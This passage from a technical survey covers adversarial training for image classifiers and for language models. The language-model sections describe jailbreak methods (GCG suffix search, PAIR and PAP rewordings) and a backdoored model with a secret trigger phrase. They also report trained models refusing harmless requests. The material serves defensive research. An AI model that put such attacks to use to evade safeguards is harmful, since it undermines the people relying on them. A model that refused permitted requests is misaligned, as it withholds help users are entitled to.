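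They also tested attacks that mix two types of perturbation on the same image. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing noise with spatial changes lowered accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Their theory predicts this pattern for models that are nearly linear around the data.

A network trained on MNIST against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations together, with radii of 0.3, 2 and 10, looked robust in all three norms under gradient-based attacks but kept only about 50% accuracy under gradient-free attacks. It had learned the same thresholding filters as the ℓ∞-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and these filters mask the gradients that gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks use.

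Adversarial training can itself cause this fault. The loss on perturbed images falls if the network resists the perturbations, but also if its gradients keep the search from finding effective ones. A network trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations had a lower training loss under gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks than networks trained against those attacks, although it was much less robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations.

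### Choosing the norm at every step

In AVG and MAX training, each search stays inside its own ball. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, replaced the separate searches with a single one, called multi steepest descent (MSD). Each step of the search runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation.
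2. For each norm, take the steepest step in that norm and project the result into that norm's ball.
3. Compute the loss at each of these candidates and keep the one with the highest loss.

The next step starts from that candidate, whichever norm produced it. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 steps are those of ordinary PGD. The steepest ℓ1 step changes only the pixel with the largest gradient, which is too slow on a full image, so in practice the step changes the several pixels with the largest gradients. Because the candidates share one gradient, MSD needs only about twice the computation of single-norm training. With three norms, AVG and MAX need about three times the computation of single-norm training.

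Maini and colleagues compared the three rules on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST they used a four-layer convolutional network with radii of 0.3 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ1. For CIFAR-10 they used an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) with radii of 0.03, 0.5 and 12 for the same norms.

| Union accuracy | AVG | MAX | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34.9% | 42.1% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40.6% | 34.9% | 47.0% |

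MSD was also easier to tune. On MNIST, only 10% of the settings tried for MAX gave more than 40% accuracy, while about 40% of those tried for MSD gave more than 50%. Nearly all the networks had more than 50% accuracy against gradient-based attacks alone, so most of the failures came from gradient masking. The MSD network had fewer thresholding filters.

The advantage on CIFAR-10 disappeared in a later comparison. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, trained the same architecture at almost the same radii and measured a union accuracy of 44.0% for MAX and 43.9% for MSD. The 12-point gap in the original experiment therefore probably came from how well each method was implemented and tuned.

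### Why two norms may be enough

Croce and Hein also argue that training can often leave out the ℓ2 attack. Their argument is easiest to follow in two dimensions, where an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1 is a square with corners at (±1, ±1) and an ℓ1 ball of radius 1.75 is a diamond with corners at (±1.75, 0) and (0, ±1.75). Each shape's corners stick out through the sides of the other, so together they form an eight-pointed star.

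The convex hull of the square and the diamond is the smallest convex shape that contains both. It is an octagon whose edges join each corner of the square to the neighbouring corners of the diamond, filling in the star's notches.

| Point | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 1 | Corner of the square |
| (1.75, 0) | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 | Corner of the diamond |
| (1, 0.75) | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1 | Bottom of a notch |
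| (1.12, 0.84) | 1.96 | 1.40 | 1.12 | On an edge of the octagon, outside both balls |

The star's boundary is closest to the centre at the bottoms of the notches, so the largest circle inside the star has a radius of 1.25. The largest circle inside the octagon has a radius of 1.4 and touches the edge at (1.12, 0.84). This point is a mixture of 84% of (1, 1) and 16% of (1.75, 0). A linear classifier's score at a mixture is the same mixture of its scores at the two corners. If both scores have the correct sign, so does the score at every point between the corners. A linear classifier that is robust on both balls is therefore robust on the whole octagon, including every ℓ2 perturbation of length up to 1.4.

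The difference is much larger in high dimensions. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii of 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 12 in ℓ1, the largest ℓ2 ball inside the union has radius 0.22, while the largest inside its convex hull has radius 0.62. The usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5 lies between the two. The hull's ℓ2 radius is approximately √(ε₁ε∞), where ε₁ and ε∞ are the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ radii.

The argument is only a conjecture for neural networks, because they aren't linear. Croce and Hein tested it by fine-tuning a ResNet-18 at several pairs of radii with the same value of √(ε₁ε∞). Across these pairs, the ℓ2 radius that the union alone guarantees rose from 0.13 to 0.44, but the networks' measured ℓ2 robustness hardly changed, as the convex-hull argument predicts.

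### Extreme-norm training

The resulting method, extreme-norm adversarial training (E-AT), uses only one attack per batch, either ℓ1 or ℓ∞. For fine-tuning, it chooses each norm with probability proportional to the network's recent training error under attacks in that norm. If the error is 80% under ℓ1 and 40% under ℓ∞, each batch has a two-thirds chance of using ℓ1. Stochastic adversarial training (SAT), an earlier method, also uses one attack per batch but picks at random among all three norms.

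Croce and Hein compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, using radii of 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. The accuracies below are for training from scratch, and the times are for one epoch of fine-tuning the same architecture.

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.0% | 48.1% | 59.7% | 6.3% | 6.3% | 151 |
| AVG | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | 479 |
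| MAX | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 466 |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | 306 |
| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% | 161 |
| E-AT | 81.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 160 |

E-AT comes within two percentage points of the best union accuracy and uses about a third as much compute as MAX. Its ℓ2 accuracy is slightly higher than MAX's, even though it is not trained on ℓ2 attacks.

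E-AT takes little computation, so it is practical to convert large networks that others have already trained. Croce and Hein took a WideResNet-70-16, a very large network trained against ℓ∞, which had 65.6% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack but 8.1% under ℓ1. Three passes of E-AT raised its union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2% and lowered its ℓ∞ accuracy by 11.3 points. On ImageNet, with radii of 4/255, 2 and 255, a single pass raised the union accuracy of XCiT-S, a small vision transformer, from 2.7% to 26.7%.

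### Aligning the answers under two attacks

Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, observe that fine-tuning an ℓ∞-trained network on ℓ1 perturbations quickly reduces its ℓ∞ robustness. They apply worst-type training to the two norms whose balls have the largest volumes, which are ℓ1 and ℓ∞ at the usual CIFAR-10 radii. For images that the network still classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack, they add a penalty equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's class probabilities under the ℓ∞ attack and those under the ℓ1 attack. This pulls the ℓ1 predictions towards the correct ℓ∞ ones.

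RAMP also uses ordinary training. After each pass, it compares the weight changes from ordinary and adversarial training in each layer. It mixes part of the ordinary change into that layer's update only if the two changes point in broadly similar directions.

For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch at the usual radii, RAMP reached a union accuracy of 44.6%, with a spread of 0.6 points between runs. MAX reached 44.0% with a spread of 0.7, so this is not clear evidence of an improvement. In fine-tuning, RAMP beat E-AT by more, 1.7 to 4.8 points across five CIFAR-10 networks, and its best result was 53.3% with the WideResNet-70-16. On ImageNet, XCiT-S reached 29.1% with RAMP and 23.4% with E-AT. But Croce and Hein had reported 26.7% for E-AT with the same architecture and radii, so differences between implementations or tests can be more than half as large as this gain.

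Jiang and Singh also provide a test of the convex-hull argument. They raised the ℓ2 radius to 1.5, well beyond the 0.62 that ℓ1 and ℓ∞ training should cover. E-AT, which trains on no ℓ2 perturbations, then had a union accuracy of 25.5%, compared with 35.6% for MAX and 37.1% for RAMP. E-AT was weakest against ℓ2 perturbations, as the convex-hull argument predicts.

### Certificates for several norms

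Jiang and colleagues apply similar ideas to certified training. Their method, CURE, searches for a damaging perturbation in each norm, computes interval bounds for a small box around it, and trains on the resulting losses. Another loss term aligns the bounds for ℓ2 with those for ℓ∞ on images for which the network is already certified. They used a seven-layer convolutional network and, for CIFAR-10, perturbation radii of 8/255 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ1.

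| Certified training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| ℓ2 only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| Worst type | 51.5% | 33.9% | 19.5% | 21.6% | 16.8% |
| CURE from scratch | 49.5% | 34.2% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 26.3% |
| CURE fine-tuning | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 29.3% |

The fine-tuned network has the highest certified union accuracy, but its accuracy on unaltered images is 11.6 points lower than the ℓ∞ network's. Its 29.3% can't be compared with RAMP's 44.6%, because the ℓ1 radius is 1 instead of 12. The best variant also depends on the data. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the simplest variant did best at much smaller radii. It randomly assigns half of each batch to each norm, and it reached 23.5%, compared with 22.4% for CURE training from scratch and 16.6% for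 fine-tuning.

### Adding new attacks later

All these methods assume that the trainer knows every perturbation type from the start. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, instead reveal the attacks one at a time and fine-tune the network after each. Their theorem bounds the difference between a network's losses under two attacks by how far each attack can move the network's raw class scores. They therefore add a penalty to the training loss:

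$$\lambda\max_{x'\in C(x)}\|h(x')-h(x)\|_2$$

Here h(x) is the list of raw scores for image x, and C(x) is the set of altered images that the current attack allows. The penalty resembles the one in TRADES but uses Euclidean distance to measure the change.

One experiment used a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and introduced attacks in the order ℓ2 (radius 0.5), small warps, ℓ∞ (8/255) and colour shifts. After training on ℓ2 alone, accuracy under the warps was 48.2% with the penalty and 2.1% without it. Fine-tuning on the warps alone then lowered accuracy under ℓ2 attacks by 7.6 points with the penalty and by 24.3 points without it.

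The table gives the results after all four attacks. Methods that use one type of perturbation per batch choose each type with probability proportional to the network's recent errors on it, as in E-AT.

| Training | Unaltered | Union | Total hours | Hours for the last update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX from scratch on all four | 84.3% | 37.4% | 61.1 | 61.1 |
| Continual, MAX | 83.6% | 36.0% | 26.8 | 8.5 |
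| Continual, one type per batch | 86.6% | 29.4% | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Continual, one type per batch, with penalty | 87.6% | 34.9% | 26.9 | 3.4 |

Adding the penalty raises union accuracy by 5.5 points. Continual MAX training reaches a slightly higher union accuracy in the same total time, so the penalty's main advantages are a faster response to each new attack and better accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch on all the attacks gives better results than the continual method.

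### Letting part of the network vary with the threat

Two methods from 2026 avoid using exactly the same parameters for every threat. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, build a mixture of experts, a network in which a router sends each input to one of several specialised versions of a layer. They begin with one network trained against ℓ1 and another trained against ℓ∞, whose weights are θ₁ and θ₂, and connect them with a curve:

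$$\phi(t)=(1-t)^2\theta_1+2t(1-t)\,\omega+t^2\theta_2,\qquad 0\le t\le1$$

Every value of t gives a complete network. Training keeps the two ends fixed and adjusts ω, using MSD to attack networks sampled along the curve. Networks near each end are most robust to perturbations in that end's norm, while robustness to ℓ2 perturbations is higher in between.

The experts come from different points on the curve and share all layers except those that affect robustness most. An attacker could try to make the router send an ℓ1 perturbation to an expert that resists only ℓ∞, so Zhang and Wang exclude any point on the curve whose accuracy in its worst norm is too low. In August 2026 they reported union accuracies 2.37 points above the strongest competing method on CIFAR-100 and 2.13 points above on ImageNet-100, in tests with wide residual networks and vision transformers.

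Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, vary the size (radius) of the attack instead of its norm. They train one network on radii from 0 to 8/255 and give it the radius as an extra input, which rescales and shifts its internal signals. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way scored 93.9% on unaltered images and 45.2% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. Separate networks trained for those two conditions scored 95.1% and 43.1%. An ordinary network that was not given the radius, and was trained on radii chosen uniformly at random, scored 87.6% and 39.2%. Its lower score on unaltered images may be partly due to the choice of radii, because Hou and Liu trained their own network on a mixture that gave unaltered images extra weight.

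The approach did much worse on Tiny-ImageNet, where a WideResNet-28-10 scored 21.8% at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for a network trained only at that radius. The method also needs an estimate of the attack's size, which a real attacker has no reason to reveal. However, Hou and Liu report that the network still transfers well when the estimate is wrong.

### Training with a learned distance

Another way to cover many perturbation types is to define a single set by how different two images look. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020), by Laidlaw and colleagues, does this with LPIPS, the learned measure of visual difference. A trained image network converts an image x into a long list φ(x) of normalised internal signals, and the distance between two images is the Euclidean distance between their lists. The perturbation set is then

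$$\{x':\ \|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

Moving a pen stroke by one pixel changes many pixel values completely but may barely change an image network's internal activations. A set of images whose activations are close to the original's can therefore include small warps and colour shifts as well as faint noise. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) searches this set for images that increase the model's loss and trains on them. Laidlaw and colleagues describe it as the first adversarial training method they know of that generalises to unforeseen threats without refusing to classify some inputs.

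Croce and Hein tested this claim on CIFAR-10 with eight attacks that none of the networks had been trained against. Three of the attacks changed a limited number of pixels, a patch or the image's frame. The other five applied adversarially chosen fog, snow, wave-like noise, warps or JPEG changes.

| Training | Unaltered | Fog | JPEG | Average of eight | Union of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 47.3% | 0.0% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
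| ℓ∞ | 81.9% | 36.0% | 5.1% | 30.5% | 2.0% |
| ℓ1 | 83.5% | 35.6% | 25.5% | 34.9% | 8.6% |
| PAT | 82.6% | 53.5% | 13.7% | 33.9% | 8.0% |
| E-AT | 79.1% | 34.8% | 38.7% | 40.4% | 15.9% |

The robustness from PAT transferred to unseen attacks, and the PAT network was the best of these networks against fog. But training against ℓ1 alone gave about the same overall protection, and E-AT had nearly twice PAT's union accuracy. The comparison is inexact because the PAT network was a ResNet-50 and the others were WideResNet-28-10s.

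The main objection to a learned distance is that it comes from a neural network, which an opponent can also fool. The network may produce very different activations for two images that look the same, and the perturbation set then leaves out a harmless change that an attacker could use. It may also produce similar activations for images that look different, so the set may contain an image of another class, which the classifier learns to label wrongly. In 2023, Ghazanfari and colleagues proposed R-LPIPS, a version of the distance designed to be adversarially robust. An argument by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues implies that a distance free of both errors would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. A better network can therefore make these errors rarer but is unlikely to eliminate them.

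## Choosing a perturbation set for language models

Every pixel of a photograph can change slightly without altering what the picture shows, but text doesn't allow such small changes. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, so the smallest possible edit adds, removes or replaces a whole token. Tokens have index numbers, but the numbering is arbitrary, so a norm on these numbers wouldn't measure how much the text had changed.

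The number of changed tokens is a usable distance between texts, as ℓ0 is for pixels in images, but it matches meaning badly. Replacing one word turns "Never take this drug with alcohol" into "Always take this drug with alcohol". Rewording the original as "Avoid drinking while you are on this medicine" changes nearly every word but keeps the advice. A radius of one word therefore includes the reversal, and any radius large enough to include the rewording includes many more reversals.

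Most research in this area concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, describe the aim as avoiding harmful output whatever prompt the model receives. Because the aim is no longer to keep the same answer under small changes, a perturbation may change the meaning of a prompt. But trainers usually teach the model to refuse everything in the set, so if the set around a harmful request contains harmless requests, the model learns to refuse those too.

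### Four substitutes for the norm ball

| Set | What it allows | What it wrongly contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited token edits | A few tokens added or replaced | Edits that reverse or cancel the request | Full rewordings and translations |
| Synonym substitution | Each word replaced by a listed synonym | Synonyms that are wrong in context | New word order, new sentences |
| Embedding ball | A small shift in the numbers that represent each token | Points that match no text | Most real changes of wording |
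| Activation ball | A small shift in the model's internal signals | Internal states that no prompt produces | Prompts whose internal states lie further away |

The first set usually lets an attacker append any m tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and m = 10, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible suffixes, and searching them is slow because the choices are discrete. Synonym sets are smaller. A ten-word sentence with four synonyms per word has 5¹⁰ versions, or about 9.8 million. However, some synonyms fit only certain contexts. "Chilly" can replace "cold" in a weather report but not in a description of an illness. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have adapted randomised smoothing to certify models against bounded text changes, but mostly for conventional models such as sentence classifiers.

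The other two sets make the problem continuous again. A model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that PGD can perturb during training as it would an image. One widely used method keeps each perturbation inside a ball whose radius, for 7-billion-parameter models, is 5 to 7.5% of the average embedding's length. Another token could lie inside this ball only if its embedding were almost identical, so the ball probably contains hardly any text other than the original prompt. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether training on these perturbations protects against real text.

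### Training on perturbed embeddings

The method is continuous adversarial training (CAT), which Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, introduced. Each training example has a harmful request x, a safe answer y (always a short refusal) and a harmful answer ŷ. The opponent adds a perturbation δᵢ to the embedding of each token i, with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε, to make the harmful answer more likely:

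$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon\ \forall i}\ \log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)$$

The trainer then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta^*)+\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta^*)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{ordinary}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term moves the model towards the refusal, and the second moves it away from the harmful answer. The last term uses ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. This differs slightly from the min-max problem used for images, where the opponent maximises the trainer's whole loss, because here it maximises only the second term. The second term can also fall without limit, and models for which it fell very low stopped answering harmless requests, so Xhonneux and colleagues cut it off at a fixed value.

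R2D2, an earlier method, trains on suffixes found by searching actual text. It needs 2,570 passes through the network to find one adversarial example, compared with 20 for CAT. The table shows the effect of CAT on five models. The suffix attack is GCG, which uses gradients to search for tokens to append. The rewording attack is PAIR, which uses another language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. MT-Bench scores the quality of ordinary answers out of ten.

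| Model | Suffix attack succeeds | Rewording attack succeeds | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70% → 5% | 27.5% → 15% | 100% → 100% | 5.8 → 4.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% → 5% | 40% → 40% | 97.5% → 65% | 8.1 → 7.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% → 17.5% | 90% → 77.5% | 100% → 100% | 6.7 → 5.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | 75% → 5% | 87.5% → 10% | 100% → 99% | 7.3 → 5.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.5% → 5% | 0% → 0% | 97.5% → 95% | 6.3 → 6.0 |

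Protection carried over to suffix attacks in every model, but to rewordings in only some. The attack tests used 40 requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. When Xhonneux and colleagues left the perturbations out of a variant of the method, it gave almost no protection, so the gain comes from the perturbations and not from extra training on refusals. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but their p-value of 0.0075 is what four data points would produce, and all the models were versions of Gemma.

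The measured loss of helpfulness depends on the test. When asked 5,700 multiple-choice questions in chat format, the original Zephyr refused none, the CAT version refused 217 and the R2D2 version refused 308. Standard benchmarks usually omit the chat format and so miss these refusals. The training requests were all commands in a similar style, and the trained models sometimes reacted to the style of a request instead of its content.

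### Training on perturbed activations

In latent adversarial training (LAT), the opponent changes the signals inside the network. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturbed four evenly spaced layers, each with its own ℓ2 limit, and only at the positions of the prompt's tokens. Let h be the unperturbed activations. The opponent and the trainer minimise mirror-image losses:

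$$L_{\text{attack}}=-\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid h+\delta)-\log\big(1-p_\theta(y\mid h+\delta)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{defence}}=-\log p_\theta(y\mid h+\delta)-\log\big(1-p_\theta(\hat y\mid h+\delta)\big)$$

Suppose the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.6 and the harmful answer 0.3, so the defence loss is 0.87. If a perturbation changes the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.7, the defence loss rises to 2.81 and the attack loss falls from 2.12 to 0.58. The trainer then adjusts the weights to lower the defence loss with that perturbation in place, and adds a separate loss on harmless prompts.

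On Llama-3-8B, Sheshadri and colleagues combined LAT with embedding perturbations. The suffix attack's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, and the rewording attack's fell from 8.9% to 3.3%. With refusal training without perturbations, the rates were 3.9% and 14.3%. The combined method lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. The Llama-3 experiment did not test embedding perturbations alone, so it can't show how much the activation perturbations added.

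A second experiment shows that a set of activation perturbations can cover failures that a set of text edits can't. Five models had a backdoor, a secret phrase that made them answer harmfully. A trainer who doesn't know the phrase can't include it in a set of text edits, but can perturb the activations towards harmful answers. For one of the five models, a reward model scored the answers to prompts containing the phrase at −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and +2.7 after the same training with LAT.

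Sheshadri and colleagues call a round ball "arguably unnatural" for activations, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. They also tried rescaling the space first, which amounts to using an ellipsoid. Xu and colleagues had suggested ellipsoids for features that vary unequally.

### Does the protection carry over to text?

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a theoretical reason why it might. They study a simplified transformer that sees N worked examples of a regression problem and must solve a new one. An attacker shifts M of the examples by up to ρ each. After training with an embedding radius of ε, the error under attack is at most of the order of

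$$\Big(1+\frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\Big)\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}+\text{a constant}$$

where the σᵢ measure how much the embedding step stretches its input in different directions. For a given embedding, a larger ε lowers the bound. However, the attacker in this model makes continuous changes to the input, so the theorem connects two continuous sets and leaves out the discreteness of text.

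Fu and Wang also retested CAT on six models with six text attacks. Attack success rates and helpfulness both mostly fell sharply. On Mistral-7B, the success rate of the suffix attack fell from 74.6% to 7.4%, and that of the rewording attack from 56.0% to 12.2%. The share of ordinary answers that a judge preferred to those of an older reference model fell from 91% to 16%. An attacker can extract little from a model whose answers are this poor, so part of the apparent robustness may be lost ability. Qwen2.5-7B stayed more helpful, with the share of preferred answers falling from 91% to 77%, and the suffix attack still succeeded 20.6% of the time.

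*MixAT* (2025) measures transfer more strictly, by counting a request as broken if at least one of several text attacks succeeds, which is the counterpart of union accuracy. The paper also proposes two perturbation sets. One is the union of R(x), the set of rewordings of a request, and B, an embedding ball. The other, MixAT's own, places a ball around every rewording. The table gives results for Zephyr-7B. Its last column is the share of requests the model answers in a test of harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones.

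| Perturbations in training | Rewording attack (PAP) | Suffix attack (GCG) | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Embedding ball (CAT) | 25% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Activation ball (LAT, fine-tuned on harmless text) | 30% | 20% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
| Activation ball (LAT, penalty for changed answers) | 62.5% | 45% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
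| Suffixes (R2D2) | 65% | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Rewordings | 2.5% | 55% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Rewordings or embedding ball | 2.5% | 10% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
| A ball around each rewording (MixAT) | 0% | 12.5% | 15% | 74.0% |

The networks trained on suffixes and on rewordings each resist their own kind of attack and fail against the other, much as image models do when the norm changes. CAT appears to resist suffix attacks well, but for two-thirds of the requests, at least one attack in the collection succeeds. On Llama-3-8B, CAT lowered this figure only from 90% to 82.5%. MixAT trained on PAP rewordings, so it is unsurprising that PAP never succeeded against it, but two other rewording attacks also failed on every request. MixAT's training also made it stop answering a quarter of the harmless requests.

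Hu and colleagues explain such failures by separating two errors. A search inside a ball finds the worst point near each training prompt, but the training prompts cover only a small part of what people write, and plain rewordings and translations lie outside all the balls. They use a diffusion language model to work backwards from a harmful answer to prompts likely to produce it. They generate 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, keep the 16 most effective, and apply continuous adversarial training around each. They report considerably better robustness than earlier methods. They also prove that the risk on generated prompts differs from the risk on real ones by at most 2M times the average difference between the two distributions, where M is the largest possible loss. Nobody can measure that difference for all natural language, so the bound is a reason to improve the generator but not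 a usable guarantee.

### Model size and adversarial training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger language models resist text attacks better. They fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion, for classification tasks such as detecting spam. The main attack appended ten tokens chosen by GCG.

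Size alone did not reliably protect models from attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Safety-trained Qwen2.5 models became steadily more robust with size at refusing harmful requests. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) also finds that the benefit of size depends on the type of attack, based on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

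Adversarial training had a much more consistent effect. Each round added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more total computation to reach a given level of robustness. Models that were more robust before adversarial training stayed more robust, but their advantage did not grow.

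Model size mattered more when the attack differed from those used in training. After training on suffixes, large Pythia models kept most of their protection when the extra tokens appeared 90% of the way through the prompt, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably protected when the tokens came at the start, although Howe and colleagues ran that test only once per model.

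They also compared how much computation attack and defence needed. At every model size, when the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, an attacker could keep the same success rate with less than twice as much computation. Larger models took more computation to attack, and if that trend continued, defence would eventually need less computation than attack. This extrapolates from spam detection with one training method, and the defence used GCG, which takes far more computation than embedding or activation attacks.

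### Can a bounded set describe what users write?

Any bounded set arguably misdescribes the threat, because users can write anything. The failures on rewordings, translations and tokens at the start of a prompt support this view. Hu and colleagues partly accept it by setting the radius of their embedding ball to infinity and limiting the opponent only by the number of search steps.

The argument for a defined set is that progress can't be measured without one. With a fixed set and a fixed attack, researchers can compare two defences. Howe and colleagues chose classification partly because it makes an attack's success unambiguous. For open-ended answers, another model usually has to judge whether an attack worked, and the result depends on which model is used. Sheshadri and colleagues obtained a success rate of 8.9% with one automatic judge and 54.0% with another for the same rewording attack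 on the same untrained Llama-3-8B.

The reply justifies using bounded sets for comparison, but a good score on one set is weak evidence that a model is safe in use. If *MixAT* had reported only the 12.5% success rate for suffix attacks, the CAT version of Zephyr would have seemed well protected. Testing several sets and counting a success on any of them gives a more realistic figure that researchers can still reproduce, though the figure is still a lower limit on how often a determined user could succeed.

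Another option is to limit the attacker's effort instead of the change to the text. *Risk Under Pressure* plots the risk of a harmful answer against the computation an attacker uses, so computation replaces the radius in a robustness curve. This avoids having to define a small change to a sentence. But the curve depends on which attack is run, and a person who thinks of an effective rewording uses almost no computation.

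## What larger models gain from adversarial training

A model can be flexible enough to classify every training example correctly but too simple to do the same for their perturbed versions. Suppose one class has points at (0, 0) and (4, 0), and the other has a point at (2, 1). The horizontal line at height 0.5 separates them. If an ℓ∞ opponent can change each coordinate by up to 0.8, each point can move anywhere within a square. The outer two squares reach up to height 0.8 and the middle one reaches down to 0.2, so no straight line separates the classes, but a V-shaped boundary does.

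How much the bend helps depends on the norm. A straight line can protect all three points only at radii below 0.5, whether the norm is ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1. A bent boundary can protect them up to a radius of 1 in ℓ∞, about 1.12 in ℓ2 and 1.5 in ℓ1. Beyond these radii, the perturbation regions of opposite classes overlap, so no model of any size can classify every perturbed point correctly.

### Networks too small to train

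Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size on MNIST by repeatedly doubling the size of a small network. The smallest version had two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 units in its third. Small networks trained against PGD at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 gave the same answer for every image, although the same networks became accurate classifiers with ordinary training.

The logarithmic loss helps to explain this collapse. A network that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.30 on every image, and no perturbation can raise it. Ordinary training easily finds weights with a lower loss. But if all the more useful weights available to a small network have a worst-case loss above 2.30, the constant answer does better on the min-max objective. A larger radius may have the same effect as a smaller network. When Sharma and Chen retrained an MNIST network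 at a radius of 0.4, its accuracy fell to about 11% even on unaltered digits.

Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks had lower loss on the perturbations used in training, both on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, where they compared a standard residual network with one ten times as wide. Perturbations computed on one network also did less damage to another as capacity increased. With ordinary training, larger networks were more robust to one-step attacks, especially at small radii. That gain offers little protection, since the wide CIFAR-10 network had only 3.5% accuracy under 20 PGD steps after ordinary training.

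Size also can't make up for a weak search for adversarial perturbations during training. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network trained on one-step perturbations benefits from extra width, and at twice its usual width it is nearly as accurate under one-step attacks as on unaltered images. Under multi-step attacks, its accuracy stays far below that level at every width, although wider networks usually do better.

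### Depth and width

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) studied network depth on ImageNet, using a stronger search for perturbations. They trained residual networks only on perturbed images, using 30 PGD steps at an ℓ∞ radius of 16/255, and tested them with 2,000 steps. The attacker had to make the network predict a specific wrong class, chosen at random.

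With adversarial training, going from 152 to 338 layers raised accuracy under attack by 2.4 points, while with ordinary training the same change raised accuracy on unaltered images by only 0.5 points. Accuracy under attack was still improving at 638 layers, whereas the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks had levelled off after about 200. The adversarially trained 638-layer network was also 6.1 points more accurate on unaltered images than its 152-layer counterpart.

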